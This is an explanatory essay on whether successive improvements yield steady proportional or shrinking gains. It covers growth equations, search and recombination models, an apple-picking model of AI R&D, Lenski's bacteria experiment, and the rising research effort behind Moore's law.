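# Do successive improvements bring steady proportional gains or shrinking ones?

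## What counts as steady or slowing progress

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, doubled about every two years for decades. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts growth in US income per person at around 2% a year for the past 150 years. Growth of this kind is exponential, because each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. But people usually find the easy improvements first, so one would expect each further gain to be smaller than the last or to take more resources.

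How these two observations fit together matters to economists, who want to know whether living standards can keep rising at the old rate. It also matters to forecasters of artificial intelligence, who extend trends in computing power, the efficiency of training methods and the length of tasks that AI systems complete. These trends have all been close to exponential, and the forecasts would be very different if they were about to slow. The same series of improvements can be steady by one measure and slowing by another, so it helps to define "steady" first.

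### One program, ten improvements

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and programmers improve it ten times. Here are four ways its running time could change, all starting with a drop from 100 seconds to 90.

- Equal percentages: each improvement takes 10% off the current running time.
- Equal seconds: each improvement takes off 10 seconds.
- Shrinking as 1/n: the nth improvement takes off 1/n of the current running time. The programmers have been at it for a while and the count stands at ten when the record opens, so the cuts are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on down to 1/19.
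- A floor: the program can never run in less than 40 seconds (reading its data from disk takes that long, say), and each improvement removes a sixth of the remaining gap.

| Improvements | Equal percentages | Equal seconds | Shrinking as 1/n | Floor at 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 90 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 81.0 | 80 | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| 3 | 72.9 | 70 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
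| 4 | 65.6 | 60 | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 59.0 | 50 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| 6 | 53.1 | 40 | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 7 | 47.8 | 30 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| 8 | 43.0 | 20 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 10 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 0 | 47.4 | 49.7 |

After two improvements, all four running times are within two seconds of one another. The equal-seconds column diverges first, because each improvement removes a larger percentage of the remaining time. The sixth cuts the running time by a fifth, the ninth cuts it by half, and the tenth would bring it to zero, which is impossible. The 1/n column and the column with a floor stay within half a second of each other for the first seven improvements. After fifty, the 1/n program runs in about 15 seconds, the program with a floor has levelled off at 40, and a program with equal percentage gains would take half a second.

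Measurement noise makes the patterns even harder to tell apart. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) calculate how long it would take to distinguish them in national productivity data. They compare exponential growth of 2% a year with a straight line that has the same initial slope. The gap between the two is e^x − 1 − x, where x is the growth rate multiplied by the years elapsed, or about x²/2 when x is small. With measurement noise of 1%, the gap reaches two standard deviations after about ten years.

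How visible a slowdown is also depends on where in the sequence the record begins. If the programmers had started with a first improvement that cut the running time by 10%, followed by cuts of a half, a third and a quarter of that percentage, the running times would have been 90, 85.5, 82.7 and 80.6 seconds, and 74.0 after ten improvements, which is an obvious slowdown. Far along a 1/n sequence, neighbouring gains hardly differ (1/50 against 1/51), so a short stretch looks like steady progress.

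### Per improvement, per hour, per year

The table shows how much the program gains per improvement. One could also measure its gains per hour of work or per year, and the results might differ.

Suppose the program follows the equal-percentages column, and the first improvement takes 100 hours of work and each later one takes 20% more than the one before. The tenth then takes 516 hours, so the gain per hour has fallen by four fifths even though the gain per improvement is still 10%. The gain per year depends on the size of the team as well as the program. A team that works 100 hours every year finishes six improvements in its first ten years and needs 26 years for all ten. If the team starts at 100 hours a year and its hours grow by 20% a year, it delivers one improvement a year, and the running time plotted against the date on a logarithmic scale is a straight line. If its hours grow by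 50% a year, it finishes all ten in six and a half years.

So an exponential trend in time is compatible with falling research productivity, meaning the proportional gain per unit of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats the growth rate as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. It finds that in the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Their product, the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital), fell by less than a factor of two. Chip makers similarly kept density doubling on schedule by raising research effort 18-fold.

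"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Bloom and colleagues defines an "idea" as whatever raises productivity by a constant percentage on average. Under that definition the gain per idea cannot shrink, so any slowdown has to appear as fewer ideas per researcher. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the definition for convenience and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Growth theorists describe the same pattern as a ladder on which each rung raises productivity by the same percentage but takes more work to reach than the one before.

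Lists of improvements seldom record how many hours each one took, so researchers have to find out separately. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the hours for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model. METR already knew that the average percentage gain per accepted contribution had held steady since early 2025, but not whether contributors were working harder for each one. Interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates from the code changes suggested that each 1% gain in speed took a fairly stable 16 hours or so of work. METR regards the evidence for this stability as very weak, because it is hard to estimate how much human time went into a piece of code. The 16-hour figure is also probably too low, since it leaves out much of the thinking and earlier research behind a contribution.

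### The standard equation

Economists connect level, effort and time with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that Jones uses now, it reads:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The left side is the proportional gain per year, (dA/dt)/A. The symbols on the right are these:

- A is the level of the technology on some scale where more is better, such as the speed of a program or the productivity of an economy.
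- R is research effort at a given moment, in people, hours or money.
- λ, the parallel-work exponent, describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many, because they duplicate or obstruct one another's work.
- β, the difficulty exponent, describes how fast a given proportional gain gets harder as A rises. With λ = 1, each doubling of A costs 2^β times as much effort as the doubling before it: the same again if β is 0, twice as much if β is 1, four times as much if β is 2.

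*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) puts a constant θ in front of the right side to convert the units of effort into growth. Jones leaves it out, which amounts to a choice of units. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They measure effort as spending divided by wages, which already gives less weight to less talented researchers, and they see no consensus on what other value to use.

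Many papers write the equation as dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. When β lies between 0 and 1, φ is positive, so past discoveries help researchers. A team of constant size adds more to A each year than the year before, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate from falling. The absolute additions shrink only when β exceeds 1.

Three results follow with little algebra. Start with constant effort and β above zero. Collecting the terms in A on one side gives A^(β−1) dA = R^λ dt, and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives

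A^β = A₀^β + β · R^λ · t

Once the starting level is small compared with the other term, A grows in proportion to t^(1/β), a power law in time. A is then proportional to time when β = 1, to the square of time when β = 1/2, and to the square root of time when β = 2. The annual growth rate tends to 1/(βt), so it shrinks like the gains in the 1/n column, with years in place of improvements. A larger team reaches a higher level, but its long-run percentage growth shrinks in the same way because this rate doesn't depend on team size.

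Now let effort grow at a constant rate g. For A to grow at a constant rate too, the right side of the equation must not change, which means that R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. In growth rates, λ·g equals β times the growth rate of A, and therefore

growth rate of A = λg/β

A technology that starts away from this path drifts towards it. If A grows faster than λg/β, then A^β grows faster than R^λ and A's growth slows down; if A grows more slowly than λg/β, its growth speeds up. The path is an exact version of the example of the team whose hours grew by 20% a year. Each doubling of A takes more effort than the last, but A still grows at a constant exponential rate.

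The remaining case is β = 0. The factor A^(−β) is then 1, so the growth rate is R^λ and a constant team produces exponential growth, A = A₀ · e^(R^λ · t). Enlarging the team permanently raises the growth rate, whereas with β above zero it only raises the level of A. If the team keeps growing, A rises faster than exponentially. All three cases assume that R doesn't depend on A. That assumption fails if a higher A increases research effort, as it might with automated researchers.

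The ratio λ/β is called the returns parameter, r. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines it using the steady path above, where outputs grow at r times g% a year if inputs grow at g% a year. On that path, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort. This reading assumes that the extra effort comes from a growing team. If a team of fixed size works for twice as long, λ has no effect and A eventually gains 1/β doublings.

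Models of AI progress put numbers into the equation. *GATE* (2025), a forecasting model of AI automation, takes r for software to be 1.25 and λ to be 0.4, which gives a β of 0.32, uncertain by about a factor of ten. At that value, each doubling would take a team of fixed size about 25% longer than the one before. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues that both the models and the data behind such estimates are flawed.

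### An example with β = 1

Let A be the speed of the 100-second program, with A = 1 at the start, and let β and λ both be 1. Ten programmers work on it and θ is 0.01, so speed at first grows by 0.01 × 10 = 10% a year. Because β is 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to A, so the same ten programmers add 0.1 to A every year. Speed doubles in the first 10 years, again in the next 20 and again in the next 40. After those 70 years, the program runs in 12.5 seconds and growth has slowed to 1.25% a year.

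If the team instead grows by 10% a year, A follows e^(0.1t) exactly. Speed doubles every 6.9 years, and the program's running time falls to 12.5 seconds in just under 21 years, when the team has 80 people. Either way, the three doublings take 700 person-years: 100 for the first, 200 for the second and 400 for the third.

Suppose hiring stops at that point. The 80 programmers need 10 years for the next doubling and 20 for the one after. Progress slows only because hiring has stopped, since each doubling still takes twice as much work as the one before. But someone who saw a chart of speed against time, with its long exponential growth and then a slowdown, might well conclude that the easy ideas had run out.

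With λ = 0.5, the constant team would do no worse if θ were set so that it started at the same 10%, but the growing team would do worse. Expanding the team by 10% a year would now support only 5% annual growth in speed, and the team would have to expand by 20% a year to keep speed growing at 10%.

### Straight on one scale, bent on another

Each column in the table of running times is a straight line on some scale and a curve on the scales that suit the others. The equal-seconds column is straight on a plain chart of running time but curves upwards when converted to speed, from 1.25 times the original speed after two improvements to 10 times after nine. The 1/n column is curved as running time but straight as speed, since every improvement adds a ninth of the original speed. The equal-percentages column is straight on a logarithmic chart of either time or speed. The column with a floor is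 straight only on a logarithmic chart of running time minus 40 seconds, and an analyst who guessed the floor at 35 or 45 seconds would see a curve there too.

Whether progress looks steady or slowing can also depend on whether it is measured by error rate or accuracy. If a system's accuracy goes from 92% to 96%, 98% and 99%, its error rate halves each time, but its accuracy gains shrink from 4 points to 2 to 1, which looks like rapidly diminishing returns.

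The value of β also depends on the scale. Replacing A with its square doubles the growth rate, halves β and doubles r, although nothing in the world has changed. Comparisons of β between two technologies are therefore reliable only to the extent that their scales match. Squaring keeps exponential growth exponential, but taking a logarithm does not. As a working rule, Erdil and colleagues suggest using whichever of a measure X, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. The rule is sensible, but applying it requires knowing beforehand something close to what the data were supposed to show.

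Describing AI progress as "linear" or "accelerating" can mean very different things on different measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several capability measures, including the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon because this makes the trend roughly linear. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means that task length is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. On any one measure, several accelerating curves predict about equally well, so Epoch AI does not settle on a precise growth rate.

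Jones and colleagues argue that total factor productivity, the standard example of exponential growth, grows by equal additions. With its 1947 level set to 1, US productivity has risen by about 0.025 a year, which was 2.5% growth at first and half that forty years later, when the level had doubled. They fit a straight line and an exponential to the years up to 1983 and extend both to 2019. Only the exponential overshoots actual productivity. On their account, steady additions appear as the well-known productivity slowdown when growth is measured in percentages.

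In the online exchange *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, one participant relays the reply that exponential models perform better over longer periods, and that the linear model's recent success owes more to assumptions about the errors than to assumptions about growth. This objection has some merit. By the paper's own estimates, the yearly addition to TFP more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950, and a line that occasionally steepens can be hard to distinguish from an exponential over a long enough period.

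Jones and colleagues also infer that φ is close to zero, which would put β near 1. Equal additions imply β = 1 if research effort is constant, as with the ten programmers, but effort in the United States rose many times over in the same decades. If a growing team adds only a constant amount each year, either difficulty is rising more steeply or the extra members add very little. Jones includes the number of researchers in the equation and, with λ set to 1, gets a β of about 3 for the US economy.

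## Why later improvements may be harder to find: models of search

Researchers estimate the difficulty exponent β in the growth equation from data, but the equation doesn't explain why one doubling should take more work than the last. Models of search offer a possible explanation. They describe how people find improvements and what each discovery leaves to be found, and the pattern of gains follows from that.

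### Random draws

Suppose the programmers from the earlier example have no idea what makes a program fast, so they write new versions at random, time each one and keep the fastest so far. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) used this kind of random search to explain why a product's unit cost tends to fall as a power of the number of units made.

In the simplest case, the cost of each new version is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best version so far costs c, the next attempt beats it with probability c, and a version that beats it costs c/2 on average. Each improvement therefore halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is, but each halving also doubles the expected number of attempts before the next improvement. The expected saving per attempt is c · c/2, which is a fraction c/2 of the current cost and so shrinks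 as the cost falls. As a result, the cost after t attempts falls in proportion to 1/t. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives the exact average as 1/(1 + t), which is 0.1 after 9 attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999.

For other distributions there is a handy rule: the best of n draws lies near the value that one draw in n exceeds. If P(x) is the chance that a draw exceeds x, the best value Z roughly solves P(Z) = 1/n. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves a precise version that holds for any continuous distribution. What matters is how quickly P(x) falls for large x, in the "tail" of the distribution:

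- With a power-law or Pareto tail, P(x) = x^(−β), so Z = n^(1/β). Each doubling of the number of draws multiplies the best value by the same factor.
- With an exponential tail, P(x) = e^(−x), so Z = ln n. Each doubling of the number of draws adds the same amount, 0.69.

| Draws | Power-law tail, β = 2 | Lognormal | Exponential tail | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
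| 1,000 | 31.6 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 116 | 13.8 | 4.8 |

The power law and the lognormal distribution (in which the variable's logarithm is normally distributed) give almost the same result after a hundred draws, but differ by a factor of nearly nine after a million. So the early draws are a poor guide to which distribution the searchers are drawing from.

If a team of constant size makes the same number of draws every year, the best value found grows as t^(1/β) with a power-law tail and as the logarithm of time with an exponential one. If the number of draws per year grows at a constant rate g, the power-law tail gives exponential growth at the rate g/β. With the exponential tail, the best value rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero even though the number of draws keeps growing. The power-law result is the growth equation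 with λ = 1 and the tail exponent as the difficulty exponent. Muth's evenly spread costs are the case β = 1 when measured as speed, 1/c, instead of cost.

How often a new record occurs doesn't depend on the tail of the distribution. The nth draw is the best so far with probability 1/n, so we should expect about seven records in the first thousand draws and only about seven more in the next 999,000. To keep setting records at a steady rate, the total number of draws has to grow exponentially over time.

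*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) used this to explain why US patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant while research employment rose sixfold over four decades. In the model, a patent is a record, meaning a draw that beats the best existing technique, so it can take more and more researchers to produce the same number of patents a year. Steady productivity growth also requires the average patent to improve on the best technique by a constant percentage. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), shows that only distributions from the Pareto family have this property.

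This is a neat account, but the shape of the tail is inferred from the growth it is supposed to explain. The model also leaves out spillovers, so a discovery never improves what remains to be found. Kortum left them out for simplicity and suggested, as a next step, letting research successes shift the distribution.

### Parts that have to change together

Most technologies have many parts, and a change to one of them often forces changes to others. McNerney and colleagues simplified an earlier model by Auerswald and others to work out what this does to the rate of improvement. A design consists of n components, each with its own cost. One component might be the step "move a box across a room", which a forklift does at first and a conveyor belt later. Each attempt at improvement goes as follows:

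1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it. With the first one included, there are d of them.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of the d components.
4. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum; otherwise keep the old ones.

The difficulty comes from the third step, because one good draw among several bad ones is of little use. If new costs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the d components currently cost C in total, with C below 1, the chance that d new draws sum to less than C is C^d/d!. For three components with a total cost of 0.6, the chance is 1 in 28. When the total falls to 0.3, the chance falls to 1 in 222, about an eighth of what it was. For a single independent component, halving the cost would only halve the chance of improvement.

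A success still brings the same average percentage gain at every stage (a quarter, when d is 3), so all the slowing comes from the longer wait for each success. The cost eventually falls as t^(−1/d), where t is again the number of attempts. McNerney and colleagues also allow for components that are inherently harder or easier to improve. If the share of possible costs below c is proportional to c^γ, the cost of the whole design falls as t^(−1/(γd)). If the level of technology in the growth equation is the inverse of cost, β equals γd.

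With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost to 50% of its earlier level when d = 1, 71% when d = 2, 79% when d = 3 and 84% when d = 4. Studies of manufacturing often find that costs fall to about 80% with each doubling of cumulative production, which would correspond to γd = 3. This agreement gives the model only limited support, because nobody has a good independent way of measuring γ, and almost any observed figure would fit some combination of γ and d. Cumulative production is also only a stand-in for the number of attempts, and economists disagree about whether it is the best one.

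The number of components has no effect on the exponent. A machine with a thousand independent parts eventually improves at the same rate as one with ten, but after a longer slow start. Engineers who want faster progress should therefore reduce the connections between parts, even if that means using more parts.

In real designs, some components have many more connections than others. A component can improve in any attempt that redraws its cost, so its progress depends on the smallest group of components it can be redrawn with. The component whose smallest group is largest improves most slowly and comes to dominate the total cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one, four components tied for slowest, and costs fell smoothly. In another, a single component was much slower than the rest, and costs stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped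 sharply whenever that component improved. In this model, a long plateau does not prove that improvements have run out.

The search in this model is blind, with three components redrawn at random. People who understand a technology use what they know of physics and earlier designs, and they sometimes change which parts depend on which. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both points and expect the exponent to change when those dependencies do. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects to this whole family of models, including Muth's, because none of them represents the exchange between science and technology. The omission matters because a new scientific result can open up possibilities that weren't in the original distribution.

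### Combining old ideas

A discovery may also give people more ideas to try, since they can combine it with what they already know. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones.

The number of combinations grows extremely fast. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then make 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61 ideas, for a total of 210. Further rounds bring the total to about 320, then 610, 1,900 and 19,000. The growth rate dips at first, from 49% to 41%, and then rises without limit. But going from 1,900 ideas to 19,000 requires testing 1.7 million pairs. In Weitzman's model, the capacity to process combinations soon limits growth, rather than the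 supply of them.

Jones combines recombination with random draws. In his model, an idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each of N known ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. The value of each recipe is a random draw, and the economy uses the best one. If the draws have an exponential tail, the best of 2^N is worth about ln(2^N), or 0.69 · N. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes, the best of which is worth about 7. Twenty make about a million, with a best value of about 14, and forty make about a trillion, with a best value of about 28. Better recipes are exponentially rarer, but the number of recipes also grows exponentially with N, so the best value rises in proportion to N. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage a year, so does the value of the best recipe, and steady proportional growth no longer requires Kortum's power-law tail.

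The result still depends on the tail:

| Distribution of recipe values | Number of recipes grows exponentially | Number of ingredients grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | exponential growth | explosive growth |
| Lognormal | growth rate falls towards zero | growth rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | equal additions | exponential growth |
| Normal | shrinking additions | exponential growth, at half the rate of ingredients |
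| Gompertz (a very thin tail) | additions shrink faster still | equal additions |

So recombination widens the range of cases in which steady exponential growth is possible, without guaranteeing it.

Patent counts offer a way to choose between the two accounts. With a power-law tail, each record improves on the last by a roughly constant percentage, so a constant number of patents a year is enough for steady growth. With a thin tail, each record is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires an exponentially rising number of patents. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's power-law model. By 2019 the number had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Jones calculates that this increase would have raised growth eightfold in Kortum's model, but actual growth did not rise by anything close to that.

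Changes in patent law may explain part of the increase, so Jones also looks at "breakthrough" patents, which other researchers had identified by comparing the text of each patent with that of earlier and later ones. The number of these patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it hardly grew between 1950 and 1980. He concludes that the evidence favours recombination and thin tails, but grants that good measures of innovation don't exist.

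Adding a twenty-first ingredient means learning the value of a million new recipes, and adding a forty-first means learning the value of a trillion, yet both take the same amount of research in the simplest version of Jones's model. Jones argues that people can discard most combinations at a glance. The economist George Akerlof is said to have remarked that most of them are "like chicken ice cream", and chess grandmasters find strong moves without considering every line of play. If instead each researcher could evaluate only a fixed number of recipes a year, the number evaluated would grow no faster than total research effort, and an exponential tail would again produce equal additions. Jones also assumes that the values of different recipes are independent, which is doubtful for two recipes that share thirty-nine of their forty ingredients.

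In a job-market paper, Teng, an economist at Yale, raises the possibility that more recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas and so slows progress.

### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, wanted to explain why AI agents could already improve on heavily optimised programs and yet hadn't replaced the researchers who wrote them. Both authors work at METR. In their model improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an agent can reach only the lower ones, though it picks more cheaply. The share of apples left on the tree is

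remaining = s · e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − s) · e^(−hx)

Here s is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x and y are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of money. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones. Taking out the common factor makes the difference between the pickers easier to see:

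remaining = e^(−hx) · [s · e^(−ay) + 1 − s]

People search the whole tree at random, so the number of apples they find with the next dollar is proportional to the number still hanging. Their factor, e^(−hx), therefore shrinks by the same fraction with every unit of spending, whatever anyone has picked before. The agent's factor, in square brackets, starts at 1 and never falls below 1 − s, because the agent finds no more apples once the low ones are gone, however much is spent on it.

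For a 100-second program that can never run in less than 40 seconds, the apples are the 60 seconds that could be removed. Suppose the agent can reach half of them (s = 0.5) and finds them at a rate of a = 1 per thousand dollars, ten times the human rate of h = 0.1.

| Spending | Agents only | People only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
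| $1,000 | 81.0 | 94.3 | 81.0 |
| $2,000 | 74.1 | 89.1 | 74.1 |
| $5,000 | 70.2 | 76.4 | 65.2 |
| $10,000 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 55.3 |
| $20,000 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 45.6 |
| $30,000 | 70.0 | 43.0 | 42.1 |

The agents are far ahead after $2,000 and almost finished after $5,000. People overtake them at about $6,900. The best plan is to use agents until their next dollar saves no more time than a dollar spent on people, which happens when

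y = (1/a) · ln[s(a − h) / ((1 − s)h)]

With these numbers, that is ln 9, or about $2,200. From then on, all the money goes to people, who make progress at the same proportional rate as before. The agents save the project about $3,700 in total, no matter how long the work continues. By contrast, in the models of automated research where AI speeds up or replaces researchers, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress.

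It also follows that a second run of the same agent would add much less than the first. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on such problems in March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one place and about a month in another. A new model with a longer reach would bring another jump. If it could reach three quarters of the apples, agents alone could get the program down to 55 seconds. With new models every few months, the jumps might well blend into a smooth curve, which is roughly what Cunningham and Shetty expect. The NanoGPT speedrun is a natural place to test the idea, as agents there work on a script that people have already improved many times.

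People in this model remove a constant fraction of the remaining gap between the running time and its floor, like the programmers in the earlier column with a floor, so their percentage gains also shrink. The first $10,000 spent on people cuts the running time by 38%, the second by 22% and the third by 11%. Removing a constant fraction of the gap gives endless exponential improvement only if the quantity being reduced, such as a cost, can fall to zero.

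Cunningham and Shetty can connect their tree to the growth equation only by using a scale that gives the last apples great weight. They set the level of technology equal to [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β), where "remaining" is the share of apples still on the tree. With β = 1, picking the first 63% of the apples raises the level of technology as much as picking the next 23%, and human effort alone produces unlimited growth. Whether it makes sense to value apples this way depends on the technology.

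Two assumptions make the agents look worse than they might be in practice. In the model, a human discovery never brings new apples within the agent's reach, although the authors think this happens in reality. The model also assumes that no apples grow back, whereas in a recombination model every apple would lead to several more.

### Bacteria that keep improving

These models are hard to test on human research because the number of searchers, their tools and their goals all change. Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment keeps such conditions nearly constant. Every day, researchers move 1% of each of twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* into fresh medium with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which can be revived to compete directly against their descendants.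 Fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by their ancestors' in such a competition.

Fitness rose in large steps over the first 2,000 generations or so, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, and much more slowly later. One might have guessed that the bacteria were approaching a limit. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves over 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which levels off, and the other was a power law, which slows down but has no limit. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the best fits, with w for average fitness relative to the ancestor and t for generations:

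- hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 · t/(t + 4431)
- power law: w = (0.00515 · t + 1)^0.0950

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The hyperbola and the power law stay within 0.03 of each other from generation 5,000 to 40,000. Both fitted the data well, though the power law fitted much better. Prediction was a more telling test than fit. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the early part of the record, such as the first 20,000 generations, the hyperbola consistently underestimated later gains, while the power law predicted them accurately.

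Lenski and colleagues then followed the bacteria for another 10,000 generations, to generation 60,000. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, using a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the common opponent so that they could measure small differences. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%, but the actual gain was 5.1%. Both predictions were too low, though the power law's error was only just statistically significant. The researchers had fitted both curves to data up to generation 50,000, so only the last 10,000 generations tested the predictions on new data. Over those generations, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 0.5% and the power law 1.7%, while the bacteria gained 2.7%. That was no smaller than their 2.4% gain over the previous 10,000 generations, but with so few populations the experiment could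 easily have missed a slight slowdown.

The fitted power law has no upper limit, but it implies progress so slow that it is hard to distinguish from a ceiling in practice. If the law is read as a growth equation with constant effort, β is about 10.5. Fitness would first double after about 286,000 generations, or 120 years of daily transfers, and the second doubling would take more than 170,000 years.

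Wiser and his co-authors also derived a power law from a simple model of how the bacteria evolve, in which lineages with different useful mutations compete and a useful mutation helps an already fit bacterium less than an unfit one. The model predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster, and they did. This resembles the effect of extra draws in the search models, but here the benefit of each mutation shrinks, while in Muth's model successes stay the same size and only become rarer. When Good and Desai (2014) examined the same experiment in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, researchers still poorly understood how much such interactions between mutations matter for long-run evolution.

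The choice of scale may matter here too. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, show with simulated bacteria that fitness can level off when measured per daily cycle but keep rising when measured per generation. When they reanalysed the real competitions both ways, the long-term trend was the same, although the fittest populations differed between the two measures at almost every point.

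Shorter experiments have been less decisive. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* compares several models using data from yeast that evolved for about 500 generations. The power law was the most probable model, but the data did not rule out any of the others, and in at least one case a model with saturation did almost as well.

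## Transistor density and the growing number of researchers behind it

Lenski's bacteria improve under nearly constant conditions, in a population that stays about the same size from year to year. Chip makers, by contrast, have kept adding researchers for half a century, and their accounts make it possible to compare what they spent with what they achieved.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that carry out calculations) on a processor chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year's count to the next. Bloom and colleagues use 35% as the yearly output of chip research for every year from 1971 to 2014. People have long argued over whether the law is slowing down, but a slowdown would strengthen the result, because researchers would then have achieved less than the calculation assumes.

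### Turning money into researchers

Bloom and colleagues had no headcount of the people working on denser chips, so they added up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. They included early companies such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, since leaving them out would have exaggerated the later rise. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is roughly how many graduates the money could have hired that year.

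A recount on the blog Nintil shows how much adjusting for pay matters. It covers the equipment makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. Their R&D spending rose nearly 16-fold, from $81 million in 1995 to $1,263 million in 2015. Graduate pay rose from $48,450 to $92,898 over the same years. Dividing spending by pay gives the number of effective researchers, which rose eightfold, from about 1,700 to 13,600.

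Bloom and colleagues adjusted research spending for wages instead of consumer prices because they wanted to test whether a constant number of people can produce constant exponential growth. If they can, incomes would keep rising, and research spending would rise with them even if nobody hired another researcher. Adjusting only for prices would leave this growth in the data, and research would seem to be getting less productive when it wasn't.

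By this measure, 18 times as many researchers worked on chips in 2014 as in 1971, an average increase of 6.8% a year. If each had been as productive as a researcher in 1971, density would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014. Density was still doubling every two years, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, halving about once a decade.

### The difficulty exponent for chips

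On the steady path of the growth equation, with λ set to 1, β is simply the growth of effort divided by the growth of density:

β = 6.8% / 35% ≈ 0.19

Bloom and colleagues give β as 0.2 in their table. The totals give the same result. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings. If each one takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before, effort rises by a factor of 2^(21.5β) over the whole period. Setting that equal to the 18-fold rise in effort gives a β of 0.19 again.

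Each doubling of density therefore took about 14% more work than the previous one. That increase is small relative to a doubling of density, but over 21 doublings it compounds to the factor of 18. Returns to research were strong, with a returns parameter r of about 5, which means that every doubling of cumulative research effort brought five doublings of density, or roughly a 35-fold improvement.

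Even so, the industry could not have kept up the pace without hiring more researchers. According to the equation, if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21.5 times, and by then it would have been growing at only 9% a year.

Research productivity can fall fast even in a field with such good returns, as it did here, because on the steady path it falls exactly as fast as effort grows. A rapid fall can simply mean rapid hiring. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra researchers worth paying for. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity fell more slowly, by 5.3% a year, yet they put β at 3.4, which means each doubling of the economy's productivity would take more than ten times as much research as the one before.

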